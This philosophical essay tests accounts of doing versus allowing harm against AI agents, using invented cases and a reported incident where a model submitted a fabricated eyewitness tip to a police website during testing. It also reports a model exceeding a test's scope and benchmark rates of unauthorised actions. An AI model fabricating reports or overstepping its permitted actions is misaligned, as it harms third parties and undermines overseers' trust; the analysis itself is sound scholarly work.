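# Doing harm and allowing harm: testing the philosophical accounts on AI agents

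## The distinction between doing harm and allowing harm

A person who could have prevented a harm may have either done it or allowed it. Someone who pushes a swimmer under the water does harm, while someone who watches a stranger drown when he could have thrown a rope allows it. Many people think this difference affects what a person is morally permitted to do. Some philosophers think it doesn't matter morally, and those who think it does disagree about how to distinguish doing from allowing.

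*If This Is My Body* (Woollard, 2013) introduces the subject with two stories about a man called Bob, which isolate the difference between doing harm and allowing it. In both, a poisonous snake has bitten Bob, and he will die unless he gets to a hospital at once. In Push, a boulder blocks the only road. Bob pushes it out of the way, and it rolls down the slope and kills Victor, who is stuck below. In Non-Interpose, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor. Bob could stop it by driving his car into its path, but then he would reach the hospital too late. He drives on, and the boulder kills Victor.

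Most people think Bob may drive on in Non-Interpose but may not push the boulder in Push, even though in both cases Victor dies the same death and Bob could spare him only by giving up his own life. Some readers will feel that a man may do anything to save his own life. Woollard suggests in *The New Trolley Problem* that they replace Bob's death with some smaller injury and keep adjusting it. They should eventually find an injury bad enough to excuse leaving Victor to the boulder but not bad enough to excuse pushing the boulder at him.

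The general claim behind this judgment is the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing, according to which doing harm is harder to justify than merely allowing harm, other things being equal. Allowing harm can still be wrong under the doctrine. The modern debate began with Foot's (1967) article *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. Foot points out that a man can murder his child by starvation as well as by poison, but she also thinks it would be nonsense to see no moral difference between failing to send food to a famine and sending poisoned food. Woollard argues in her survey *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II* that without the doctrine, morality would have to become either far more permissive, allowing people to kill to protect their personal projects, or far more demanding, requiring them to give up much more to rescue others.

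### Four distinctions that look like this one

Philosophers often call the harmful outcome the upshot. When somebody could have prevented an upshot, several questions about that person arise together, and only one of them is whether he did the harm or allowed it. *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh, 2025), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses counterexamples to separate that question from the others.

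Whether someone does harm or allows it is a separate question from whether they intend it, though the two are easily confused. A driver who swerves to avoid a crowd and runs over a pedestrian has killed her, even though he didn't want anyone to die. A man who lets a child drown so that he can inherit the child's fortune intends the death but only allows it.

Refraining from killing is also usually easier than rescuing, but not always. Throwing a life preserver takes only a moment. Not killing can be hard physical work, as when a person in a light vehicle with failed brakes must cling to a tree to keep the vehicle from rolling into a pedestrian.

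People also say that someone "made it happen" when they made an outcome certain, and "allowed it to happen" when they only made it possible. This difference can matter morally, but it is independent of the distinction between doing and allowing harm. A poisoner who slips small amounts of poison into her victim's meals kills him if he dies, even if he had a one-in-five chance of surviving. The only person who can water a plant makes its death certain by leaving it dry, but still only allows it to die.

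Blame causes the most trouble in practice, because people naturally decide first that someone behaved badly and then say that he "did" the harm. Whether he did it is a separate question, since people kill justifiably in self-defence, and a parent who lets his children go unfed behaves appallingly. If wrongness were part of what "doing harm" meant, the doctrine would be true by definition and therefore uninformative. Bennett (1980), in *Morality and Consequences*, therefore wants to draw the distinction in terms that have no moral content. He notes that ordinary speech often fails that standard. For example, whether we say that a man killed a houseplant by not watering it depends largely on whether watering it was his job.

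### Acting and doing harm

A fifth distinction is between harms that occur because a person acted and harms that occur because they did not. It is so close to the distinction between doing and allowing harm that many writers have treated the two as the same. At first glance, the acts seem to be cases of doing harm and the omissions cases of allowing it.

Foot argues that a person can do harm by failing to act. An actor who fails to turn up for a performance generally spoils it, and it would be odd to say that he only allowed it to be spoiled. The standard example of allowing harm by acting is a benefactor whose regular payment would feed a starving child. She rings her attorney and cancels the payment, and the child dies. Although she acted, many philosophers say that she allowed the child to die, because all she did was withdraw her own help.

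The encyclopedia credits the direct debit case to Bennett, but his own version is a little different, and he reaches a different verdict. He imagines that his accountant, through a misunderstanding, is about to sign away a tenth of his income to give an African village a well, and he telephones to stop it. Bennett puts this on the active side of his distinction because the village declines as a result of something he did. He also finds no moral difference between making the call and never sending the money, and he takes this as evidence that the distinction has no moral weight. Woollard does not dispute the facts of what is nearly the same story, but she classifies the call the opposite way, as a clear case of merely allowing harm, because the money belonged to the caller.

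Woollard also borrows a case from Jeff McMahan. A man who needs an expensive operation to avoid disfigurement snatches a rich man's wallet. The rich man chases him and gets the wallet back, and the thief is disfigured. The rich man clearly acts when he chases the thief and seizes the wallet, but it would be strange to say that he disfigured the thief.

These cases are still disputed, and someone who wants to equate doing harm with acting can contest each of them, but they mean that the equation needs an argument. The presence or absence of a command in a record does not by itself establish whether an agent did harm or merely allowed it.

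### Rachels' two cousins

The best-known attack on the doctrine is *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (Rachels, 1975), a short article in a medical journal. It describes two men, Smith and Jones, each of whom will inherit a large sum if his six-year-old cousin dies. Smith creeps into the bathroom and drowns the boy in his bath. Jones creeps in with the same plan, but as he enters, the child slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones stands by, ready to push the boy's head back under if necessary, but the boy drowns without his intervention.

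In Rachels's two cases, the men have the same motive and aim, and differ only in that Smith kills and Jones lets die. If that difference mattered in itself, he argues, Jones would have behaved less badly than Smith, and "I only let him die" would have at least some weight as a defence, but it has none. Rachels concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die, and hence that a doctor who withdraws treatment to end a patient's suffering is in no better moral position than one who gives a lethal injection for the same reason. He thinks most people disagree because most killings they hear of are murders for gain, while most cases of letting die involve humane doctors, so they mistake the badness of the motive for the badness of killing itself.

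Some critics deny that Smith and Jones are equally bad. Scott Hill, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, points out that Jones could choose between killing and letting die, whereas Smith could not because his cousin was in no danger. Hill adds a man who finds his cousin drowning and kills him anyway, and judges this man worse than either Smith or Jones. Frances Kamm imagines that killing the guilty man would bring the child back to life, and thinks it would then be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. Both arguments depend on fine judgments about strange cases, which a reader who sees no difference between Smith and Jones may well not share.

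Shelly Kagan and Warren Quinn give stronger replies because they accept Rachels's verdict on the bathtub cases. Kagan, who himself opposes the doctrine, objects to generalizing from one pair of cases to all cases. That generalization is safe only if an act's moral status is a sum to which each factor contributes a fixed amount, so that a factor that makes no difference in one case makes none in any other. But moral factors may not add. If they multiply, for example, a factor that doubles the importance of something has no effect where there is nothing to double. Different pairs of cases also give contradictory results. Bob does harm in Push and allows it in Non-Interpose. This seems to be the only difference between the two cases, as it is between Smith and Jones, but here most people see a large moral difference. If one pair proves its point, so does the other, and the distinction would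 both matter and not matter, so neither pair can prove its point.

Rachels' method may also be unreliable, because it requires people to notice even a small moral difference while contemplating a man who would drown a child for money. Richard Trammell compared this to tasting two wines mixed with green persimmon juice. The mixtures could taste the same even if the wines were different.

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, defends the doctrine by stating more exactly what it claims. It concerns what it takes to justify a harm, and it does not imply that an unjustified killing is worse than an unjustified letting-die. Quinn uses privacy as an example. A householder's right to keep the police out of his home is easier to override than his right to keep out ordinary citizens, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse than one by a neighbour. How easily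 a right can be overridden is therefore separate from how badly someone acts in violating it, and Quinn thinks blame depends far more on motive and expected harm.

Within its limits, this point seems to me decisive about the bathtub case, because neither man has any justification. Doing harm may require a stronger reason than allowing it, but Smith and Jones would meet neither requirement. In *Fifty years of killing and letting die*, Joona Räsänen and Matti Häyry make the related objection that Rachels takes intuitions from a case in which letting die is impermissible and applies them to cases in which it is permissible. His argument is still useful as a warning that having merely allowed a harm does not excuse someone, especially if he could have prevented it without sacrificing anything.

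### Why analysis comes first

Woollard concedes that pairs like Push and Non-Interpose show at most that people treat the distinction as important, and people might be wrong. A sceptic can fairly ask why it should matter how someone failed to save a life he could have saved. To answer, a defender of the doctrine must say what makes a case one of doing rather than allowing, and then show that this feature deserves moral weight.

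In her companion survey, *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, Woollard asks what the difference is before asking whether it matters, because she thinks nobody can answer the second question without answering the first. Bennett says he would not know how to think about the principle that causing a death is worse than allowing one except so far as he was clear about the difference between the two. He concludes that the difference depends on how many of a person's possible movements would have led to the outcome, and he finds it obvious that this has no moral importance. Anyone who wants to keep the doctrine has to argue that this difference does matter morally or give a better account of the distinction.

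Samuel Scheffler does not accept this order of work. He argues that holding one another responsible already commits us to some distinction of this kind, whichever analysis turns out to be correct. His argument may be a good reason to believe that a distinction exists, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular case is one of doing harm or allowing it.

The main analyses are easiest to tell apart by the question each philosopher would put to that case.

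- Counterfactual tests, of the kind that Kagan examines and Alan Donagan proposed, ask whether the harm would still have occurred without the agent, or without any exercise of the agent's power to act.
- Bennett asks whether most of the ways in which the agent could have behaved would have led to the harm, or only a few of them.
- Quinn looks for the agent's most direct contribution to the harm and asks whether it was an action or an inaction.
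- Foot asks how the agent was related to the sequence of events that ended in the harm: did he start it or keep it going, or did he let it run?
- McMahan, for cases in which someone removes a protection, asks who provided the protection and whether it was already working without further help from that person.
- Timothy Hall and Matthew Hanser ask whether such removals belong in a third category, neither ordinary doing nor ordinary allowing.
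- Woollard asks whether an unbroken chain of facts, each fit to be part of the harmful sequence, leads from the agent's behaviour to the harm, and her answer depends partly on who owns what.

The accounts agree about Bob and the boulder, or at least don't conflict, but they disagree about the direct debit. Foot can say that the benefactor allowed the child to starve, because she removed an obstacle to a starvation that was already threatening. On Quinn's account, unless he amends it, she did the harm, because her call was an action. A counterfactual test gives both answers. If the benefactor had never existed, there would have been no payment and the child would have starved anyway, so she allowed the harm. But if she had merely been asleep that afternoon, the payment would have gone through, so she did the harm.

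### Language models, agents and tool calls

These philosophers had human beings in mind. Applying their questions to software takes a little vocabulary.

A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates what is likely to come next. It calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, selects one token, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process on the longer text. A chatbot's answer takes many such rounds. On its own, a language model only produces text.

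An AI agent is a language model that is connected to software tools and chooses its next step based on the text so far. A second program, usually ordinary code, connects the two and gives the model a task and a list of available tools. The model makes a tool call by producing text in an agreed format, such as the name of a delete function followed by the name of a file, which the program runs as a command. The program then adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. This cycle repeats until the model produces a final message or something stops it.

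In moral philosophy, an agent is someone who acts and can often be held to account for it, but in computing the word is a label for a kind of program, whether or not that program can be held responsible. Woollard discusses the distinction between doing and allowing harm for driverless cars, where a machine rather than a person swerves or fails to swerve. She argues that one cannot simply assume that the distinction will fall in the same place, or matter in the same way, when a machine replaces a human agent.

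Bennett counts the ways in which a person could have moved his body, but a language model has no body to move. It outputs both medical advice for a patient and a command that erases a database as strings of tokens. The patient reads the advice and decides what to do, while other software simply executes the command. A bystander who does nothing about a drowning man may literally be standing still, whereas an AI agent that does not report a danger it has come across may have produced thousands of tokens about something else.

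## Describing what an AI agent did before classifying it

Someone who has to classify what an AI agent did usually starts with a log of the text that went into the model, the text that came out, the commands that other software ran, and the time of each. The philosophers' questions are about an agent, a piece of conduct, an upshot and the alternatives the agent had, and each of these can be identified in several ways from a log. Two careful people who have the same log and accept the same account may therefore describe the events differently and reach opposite verdicts.

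Four invented cases cover the main kinds of output.

- In Wrong Dose, a chatbot gives a person a dose ten times too high; the person takes it and falls ill.
- In Deleted Records, a coding agent told to clear test data deletes a clinic's live appointment records, and patients miss treatment.
- In Cancelled Alert, an agent that screens alarms cancels an automatic call to the emergency services while a person is trapped in a room with failing air; the person dies.
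- In Unsent Report, an agent sorting a landlord's files reads that a faulty gas heater is still in use, reports nothing, and a tenant is poisoned.

In Wrong Dose, the agent outputs text that a person acts on. In Deleted Records, it outputs a tool call. In Cancelled Alert, it outputs a tool call that disables a safeguard. In Withheld Approval, a variant of Cancelled Alert, the alert goes out only if the agent approves it, and the agent does not. In Unsent Report, the agent outputs nothing about the heater.

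### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, fast models (*System Card*, 2025), submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a police website. Anthropic disclosed the event on 9 October. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the event with other cases in which the company's models took unintended actions on real websites, and describes the real-world impact of all of them as minimal.

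Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages, including one on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com. Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic on the details. The instructions forbade the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms. The model wrote that it might have information about the case and recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. It left the name and contact fields empty, which the form allowed, and submitted the tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that the page contained no description of the killer.

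A filter marked the tip as spam, and it never reached an investigator. Fortune reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, and that they then found it in the website's records.

### Who the agent is

The agent in this case could be the model, the session, the model together with its tools, or Anthropic. The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a large file of numbers that can serve many conversations at once. The tip came from one session, a running copy of the model working through a single stretch of text. To fill in a form, that session also needed a browser and a program connecting the model to it. Anthropic had written the instructions, given the browser access to the live internet and started the run.

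The people involved did not all name the same actor. The police statement that Fortune quotes is about what "technology companies" must do to keep their systems from submitting false information. Anthropic wrote that "Claude" submitted the form. Anthropic was more exact about some separate cybersecurity incidents, saying that each had involved "a single Claude instance", meaning one running copy.

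The choice of what to count as the agent affects what the agent could have done instead. The session could have left the form alone, but it could not have cancelled the test or rewritten its own instructions, and Anthropic could have done both. In Unsent Report, the session that read about the heater may have ended weeks before the gas reached the tenant, so it matters whether a later session counts as the same agent.

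In Cancelled Alert, it matters whether the agent is the model alone or the model together with the alarm software. If the agent includes the software, the automatic call was the agent's own, and cancelling it looks like the benefactor's phone call to stop her own payment to a starving child. If the agent is the model alone, it blocked help that was coming from something else. Several accounts treat these two situations differently, and the log does not show whether the software is part of the agent.

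### Whether an output is an action at all

All of this assumes that software can be an agent in the relevant sense. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that a language model cannot be a morally responsible agent. On his view, a responsible agent must be able to commit to a course of action and answer for it, which requires having thoughts that mean something to him and being able to regard what he does as his own. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way, and a wrong reading is a malfunction rather than a mistake the thermometer has made. Keshet thinks the same is true of language models. Sampling, the random selection of each token, makes the output hard to predict but does not make anyone its author. He extends the argument to reasoning models, which can generate several lines of thought before answering, because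 they select among these by likelihood, consistency or some external score and don't recognise any of them as a reason.

Chai and Railton (2025), by contrast, treat agency as a matter of degree in *Agency in Humans and AI*. They list seven capacities: representing one's surroundings, having goals, predicting the results of different behaviours, deciding, planning, learning from error, and doing all this more or less without outside control. A sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to settle on a reef has a few of these capacities, as does a robotic vacuum cleaner, while a grain of sand in a current has none. AI agents have a good deal more agency than the larva because they take actions that change the world and form sub-goals of their own, although people still set most of their final goals.

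The two sides agree about much of the mechanism. Chai and Railton accept that most current systems are essentially token predictors, but they don't think this rules out agency. Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, object to the search for a single threshold between agents and everything else. They think philosophers dismiss artificial agents too quickly because they have adult humans in mind, while technologists overlook real differences between people and programs. Their main example is the chatbot, which is relevant to Wrong Dose, where the software only talks.

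Keshet supports his conclusion partly with an outdated claim that models learn by predicting the next token of existing text and that sampling plays no part in training. This describes the first stage of training, but developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever earned a reward. In the passage that Slashdot quotes, Anthropic warns that if training rewards working around a restriction, the model learns that the workaround earns a reward and may use it elsewhere. This is learning from the results of one's own behaviour, which is on Chai and Railton's list. But it doesn't show that anything means something *to* the model, so Keshet could drop the claim about training and keep his conclusion.

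We can classify a case without settling this dispute, because Keshet's conclusion is about responsibility, and someone can do harm without being responsible for it. A toddler who pushes a baby off a bed has hurt the baby, whether or not anyone should blame him. We can ask whether a session did or allowed a harm as long as the session could have produced different outputs, some of which would have prevented the harm. A reader who thinks that only a responsible agent can do or allow anything would need to rule out the model and the session and ask instead about the designers, deployers, users and institutions, where Keshet places the responsibility.

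### What counts as one piece of conduct

The Philadelphia event can be described in several ways. In the headline of Sinkewicz (2026), *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account, submits false murder tip*, the model "fabricates" an eyewitness account. The summary of CP24's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to police website* (2026) calls the event the latest case of a model "going rogue". Anthropic wrote that the model submitted a sensitive form "when it should not have". It is equally true that the model completed an example task. It would be strange to treat these four descriptions as four separate things the session did to the police.

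In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe describes a man who moves his arm up and down, and in doing so works a pump, fills a house's water tank and poisons the people who live there, because someone has contaminated the supply. Anscombe held that he performs one action, which has four descriptions. He may know only some of them, so his action can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another.

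Donald Davidson's *Agency* (1971) proposes a test of whether an event is a person's action. He is the agent of the event if there is at least one description under which he did it intentionally. Suppose someone empties his cup on purpose, believing that it holds tea, when it actually holds coffee. Spilling the coffee was his action, even though he never meant to spill coffee. If somebody jogs his elbow, the spill isn't his action. Supposing that a model can intend anything, the test is easy to meet in the case of the tip. If the session intended to complete an example task, then submitting a false tip was its action, even if it had no aim of misleading the police.

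Alvin Goldman disagreed about how to count acts. In *A Theory of Human Action* (1970), he treated moving the arm, working the pump and poisoning the household as distinct acts, each of which generates the next. This disagreement affects what one can expect of an account of doing and allowing. If "cancelling a call" and "clearing an item from the queue" describe a single event, an account contradicts itself when it classifies the same death as harm done under one description and harm allowed under the other. Goldman could reply that these were two acts and that each can have its own relation to the death.

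Some of the descriptions also contain a verdict. "Rogue" and "should not have" express blame, and Bennett's reason for wanting morally neutral terms applies here. A neutral description of the tip would be that the session entered two or three false sentences in a form and submitted it.

The analyst also has to decide how much of the log to treat as a unit, which could be a token, a message, a tool call or the whole run. A single token is almost always too small. In the tip to the police, for example, no single token was false. The sentences were false, but nobody received them until the session submitted the form, and an empty form would have given the police no information. The unit for the tip therefore has to include at least the text and its submission.

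A whole run usually contains both actions and omissions. In Deleted Records, the agent issued a delete command without checking which database it was connected to. We can describe the disaster as an action if we look only at the tool call, or as a failure to check if we look at the whole run. In Unsent Report, the description has to cover the whole run, because no single output was the act of not reporting the heater. Anscombe's and Davidson's point about descriptions is little help in this case because it is about events, and the relevant conduct is the absence of an event.

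### What the upshot was

It is hard to say what the false tip led to. Bonifacic (2026), in *An Anthropic model submitted a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police*, notes that the tip does not seem to have diverted police resources. Its other effects were a false entry in the tip records, the time that staff spent looking for it in October, and perhaps some distress to the victim's family when the news came out. The session created the false entry about as directly as possible, but staff spent time on it only because Anthropic notified the police and the police went to look.

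*Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the police criticised the company for taking two months to tell them. That delay was an omission by the company, and nothing in the session caused it. A person who asks only who was to blame for "the incident" will easily confuse the delay with what the agent did in the session.

People who agree on which harm is at issue can still describe it in more or less detail. The upshot in Cancelled Alert might be that a person died, that a person died that afternoon for lack of air, or that no ambulance came. Cancelling the call clearly stopped the ambulance, but the accounts differ on whether it killed the person, because the air was already failing. The level of detail also matters to any account that depends on whether the upshot would have happened without the agent. People also send false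 tips to police tip lines, so "a false tip arrived that summer" might well have been true without Claude, while "this false tip arrived on 18 July" would not have been.

### Which alternatives were open

On these accounts, an agent does or allows a harm only if it could have prevented that harm. If the agent in Unsent Report had no way to message anyone, it neither did nor allowed the harm. But even without an email tool, it could probably have mentioned the heater in its final summary for the landlord.

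For a language model, "could have" has at least three meanings. One is everything the model had some probability of producing. The last step of the calculation, a function called softmax, turns each token's score *z* into a probability by dividing e^*z* by the sum of e^*z* over all tokens. Since e^*z* is never zero, every token has some chance of selection, and so does every possible message. Keshet describes several settings that narrow this range. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens at each step, and greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, leaving one possible output for a given input. There seems to be good reason to reject this meaning, because it implies that an operator who switched to greedy decoding would remove the agent's alternatives, and with them any question of doing or allowing.

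"Could have" might instead refer to anything the surrounding software would have carried out if the model had produced it. This resembles a traditional view of human freedom, that a person could have done otherwise if they would have done so had they chosen to. It doesn't depend on the sampling settings, and one can usually check it against the list of tools. The session in Philadelphia could have gone back to the start of its task and picked something harmless to do on the page, or filled in the form without submitting it. The weakness of this meaning is that it includes outputs the model would practically never produce.

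The remaining possibility is to rerun the task and see what the model does. Its behaviour can vary a great deal between runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that a different Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, went beyond the intended scope of a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute in nine of 43 runs. It did not do so in the other 34, so it evidently had an alternative. There is no such figure for the false tip. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that the company did not say in what share of runs the behaviours appeared, so outsiders can't tell whether Claude Haiku 4.5 would usually have left the form alone.

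The firm had different alternatives. It could have forbidden form submissions or used offline copies of the websites. According to Slashdot, the firm later built a tool to block such behaviour, and in the firm's own tests the tool stopped every case in its report. Whether that tool counts as an alternative the firm had in July depends on how much time and foresight we assume the firm had.

### Determinate verdicts

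An account gives a determinate verdict on a case if it classifies the case the same way under every description the account leaves open. Some accounts settle part of the description themselves. Quinn's, for example, is based on the agent's most direct contribution to the harm, which narrows the choice of conduct. A determinate account can still be wrong. A rule that classified every harm as a case of doing would give the same verdict under every description, but it would be worthless because it would never identify a case of allowing.

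An account can reasonably give different answers about different parties, since a firm may allow harm that a session does. The problem arises when the question is about "the AI agent" and the answer depends on whether that phrase includes the alarm software.

The Philadelphia record illustrates this with the simple view that doing harm is acting and allowing harm is failing to act. Suppose the upshot is the false entry in the tip records. If the agent is the session, then on this view it did the harm, whether one looks at the submission or at the whole run. Saying that the session merely failed to stop before submitting doesn't change the verdict, because on Davidson's way of counting actions that is only another description of the submission. If the agent is Anthropic, the view gives "did" for starting a run on live websites and "allowed" for leaving form submissions off the list of forbidden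 actions, with no way to decide which of the two to look at. And if Keshet's conditions for responsibility are also conditions for acting, the view gives no verdict on the session.

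## Asking what would have happened without the agent

To apply a counterfactual test to a harm that the agent could have prevented, we imagine the same situation without the agent and ask whether the harm would still have occurred. The agent allowed the harm if it would have occurred anyway, and did the harm otherwise. This gives the expected answers about drowning, since the swimmer would have lived without the man who pushed him under, while the stranger would have drowned even without the bystander who threw no rope. The imagined course of events is called the baseline, and the verdict often depends on what "without the agent" means.

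### The agent never existed, or was somewhere else

Kagan, who ends up rejecting all these tests, asks whether the victim would have been "better off had the agent not existed" (quoted in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*). The question concerns the victim's overall welfare, so it gives the wrong answer when one person both helps and hurts another. Kagan imagines a king who stabs his wife in the leg while saving her from choking. She is better off because he exists, but he still stabbed her. Woollard fixes this by asking only about the specific harm, here the wound.

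Another of Kagan's royal cases is a counterexample even to the revised test. A king's youngest son squanders his inheritance and begs his elder brother, who is now king, for food. The brother refuses, and the younger man starves. If the elder brother had never existed, the younger would have inherited the throne and eaten well, so on this test the new king killed his brother, though he clearly only let him die.

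The software equivalent is a world in which nobody built the model, and the result again depends on the same kind of irrelevant history. Suppose the landlord in Unsent Report used to employ a clerk to read his files and dismissed her when he installed the agent. Without the model, the clerk would have read about the heater and telephoned the tenant, so by this test the agent did the poisoning. The test can also err in the other direction. In Cancelled Alert, the building's owners may have bought the alarm system only because a cheap model could weed out false alarms. Without the model there would have been no alarm and no call, so by this test the agent merely allowed the death, even though it cancelled a call for help.

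We could keep the history the same and suppose only that the agent was absent that day. Bennett, in *Negation and Abstention* (1993), objects that someone's absence can change what other people do. He imagines a vehicle rolling towards a cliff while a bystander fails to put a rock in its way. Perhaps whoever set it rolling did so only because he saw the bystander there. The vehicle would then have been safe without the bystander, even though the bystander only failed to stop it.

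Frances Howard-Snyder raises a more damaging objection in the original 2002 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. Franz, an SS officer, tortures a prisoner to death. Had he stayed home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing in the same way at the same time. The test therefore implies that Franz merely allowed the death. One might reply that a death at Hans's hands would have been a different death. Howard-Snyder answers in a note to the entry that this reply just asserts that Franz killed the prisoner, which is what the test was supposed to establish.

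An AI agent is absent in this sense if nobody gave it the job. In Withheld Approval, the alarm's calls might then go out automatically, in which case the person may live and the agent did the harm. Or each call might wait for an approval that nobody gives, in which case the person dies anyway and the agent allowed the harm. Whether the agent did or allowed the harm therefore depends on how the firm would have configured its alarm, which has nothing to do with the agent's conduct.

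### The agent did nothing

Alan Donagan's test is to imagine the agent still present but unable to act. In a passage that Bennett quotes, Donagan supposes that she is "deprived of all power of action" while her body and mind go on changing according to the laws of nature. We can picture her as asleep or in a trance. She does whatever would not have happened in that case, and she allows whatever would still have happened but that she could have prevented. This test gives the right answer about the king, since his brother would also have starved if the king had been in a trance. It is also right about the bystander, who would still have been there for the fool to see.

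Donagan added that nobody allows what comes about through another person's agency, so on his view a man who could have stopped an arsonist did not allow the fire. Bennett drops this part because it conflates whether the agent intervened with whether anyone else did.

In Bennett's counterexample, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, a man called Henry is sitting near an alarm button. A muscular spasm is about to jerk his hand onto the button, but he suppresses it. Without his agency the alarm would have gone off, so on Donagan's test Henry made it stay silent. It seems more natural to say that he just refrained from setting it off. In a case from Howard-Snyder, the test goes wrong the other way. A man wakes to see a large rock rolling towards him, and realises that if he moves it will kill some children further down the hill. He fights the urge to run, and the rock hits him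 and stops. It would also have stopped if he had stayed asleep, so on Donagan's test he merely allowed it to stop.

Bennett thinks people are guided partly by Donagan's question and partly by his own, which is how many of the agent's possible movements would have led to the harm. He thinks they are confident only when both questions lead to the same answer, so he doesn't think the odd cases refute Donagan.

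For an AI agent, the corresponding baseline is that the model produced no message or tool call at this step. This is easier to imagine than a person in a trance. Software's default settings can have the same effect as a person's spasms. Suppose the agent in Withheld Approval answers "not approved". If the alarm program treats a minute's silence as approval, the agent did the harm, because the call would have gone out if the agent had stayed silent. If the program treats silence as refusal, an agent that gives the same answer merely allowed the harm. This difference isn't absurd, since an answer that stops an imminent call is a lot like a cancellation. But nobody can classify the answer without knowing the timeout setting, which may not be in the log.

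Kagan points out that the distinction between doing and allowing harm disappears if we narrow the test again and ask whether the harm would have occurred had the agent not reacted as he did. An agent who watches Maude drown would count as having drowned her, because she would have lived if he had not refused to save her. For a model, the baseline is that it produced some other output. Every case then counts as doing harm, even Unsent Report, because an agent that could have prevented a harm always had some other output that would have prevented it.

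### The four cases and the variant under each baseline

In the table, "the agent" means a single session. Every column except the last assumes that nobody else would have made the same mistake.

| Case | Nobody built the model | Nobody gave it this job | It produced nothing at this step | Another model had the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong Dose | Did | Did | Did | Depends on the other model |
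| Deleted Records | Did | Did | Did | Depends on the other model |
| Cancelled Alert | Did, or allowed if there would have been no alarm | Did | Did | Depends on the other model |
| Withheld Approval | Did if calls would have gone out automatically, otherwise allowed | Did if calls would have gone out automatically, otherwise allowed | Allowed | Depends on the other model |
| Unsent Report | Allowed, unless a person would have read the files and reported the heater | Allowed, unless a person would have read the files and reported the heater | Allowed | Depends on the other model |

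Donagan's baseline is the only one that gives a single verdict in every row, and the verdicts are plausible. But they still depend on what counts as part of the agent. If the agent in Cancelled Alert includes the alarm software, then it would have placed no call had it done nothing, so the cancellation counts as allowing harm.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frances Kamm argues that the correct baseline is what would happen if the agent did not intervene. On her view, redescribing a case therefore doesn't change whether it counts as doing or allowing harm, even though redescription can shift people's sense of the default in experiments. Colombo (2018) replies that Kamm can be so sure of this only because she has already accepted a particular account of the distinction. Kamm also makes an exception for overdetermination, where something else would have produced the same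 harm, and this exception covers a great many cases involving software.

### When another copy would have done the same

The test counts Franz as merely allowing the harm only if Hans was available, willing and equally quick. Copies of a language model routinely meet these conditions. If one session had not received a task, the operator would often have started another session of the same model with the same instructions. With greedy decoding, the replacement would have given the same output. The test then implies that a session that deleted the clinic's records merely allowed their loss, as would any session that took its place. Donagan's test has the same problem if the surrounding program passes an unanswered request to another copy of the model.

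When a model's outputs are sampled randomly, we can only estimate what a replacement would probably have done. In the cybersecurity test described earlier, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its intended scope in nine of 43 runs. If a session that went beyond scope were replaced with a fresh run, the result probably would not have happened, so on this account the session did it. If the figure had been 42 of 43, a session that issued exactly the same commands would count as merely allowing the result. The account therefore implies that the more reliably a model causes a harm, the less any of its sessions counts as doing it, which is surely the wrong way round.

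If we treat the model as the agent, imagining the agent absent removes all its identical copies, but a competing model could still have taken its place. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test of 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. The models took unauthorised actions with side effects, such as writing to the wrong object, in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, and in 38.8% of runs on tasks designed to be ambiguous. This is roughly the mistake made in Deleted Records, and on those averages a randomly chosen replacement would more often than not have avoided it. But we can't infer from averages what a particular competitor would have done with the clinic's database, and models may well make mistakes on the same tasks. The benchmark scores actions by what the user authorised, so scoring them doesn't require guessing what would have happened otherwise.

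Woollard thinks these tests run into trouble because they all wrongly assume that an agent who does or allows a harm must make the difference to whether it occurs. An assassin who shoots a man dead has killed him even if a second assassin would otherwise have shot him. Woollard suggests that the counterfactual question may still be useful if we ask it about the agent's conduct instead of the harm. If the session had never existed, it would not have sent the delete command, so sending it was an action, even if a replacement would have sent it instead. But it would still be true that the session sent no report about the heater, so not reporting was an inaction. This solves the problem of Hans, but it only separates action from inaction. Woollard thinks that differs from the distinction between doing and allowing harm, because a benefactor who cancels a payment acts but merely allows harm.

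### The inaction baseline in AI research

AI researchers faced a similar choice of baseline when they tried to train systems to avoid needless damage. A reinforcement learning agent rewarded for crossing a room quickly may break a vase on the way, because the reward doesn't account for vases. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) studies a penalty for such side effects. At each step the agent receives *r* − *β* · *d*, where *r* is the task reward, *d* is the distance between the actual state of the world and a baseline state, and *β* sets the weight of the penalty. One of the paper's distance measures is the average loss in how easily the agent can reach other states, so the penalty is larger for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one.

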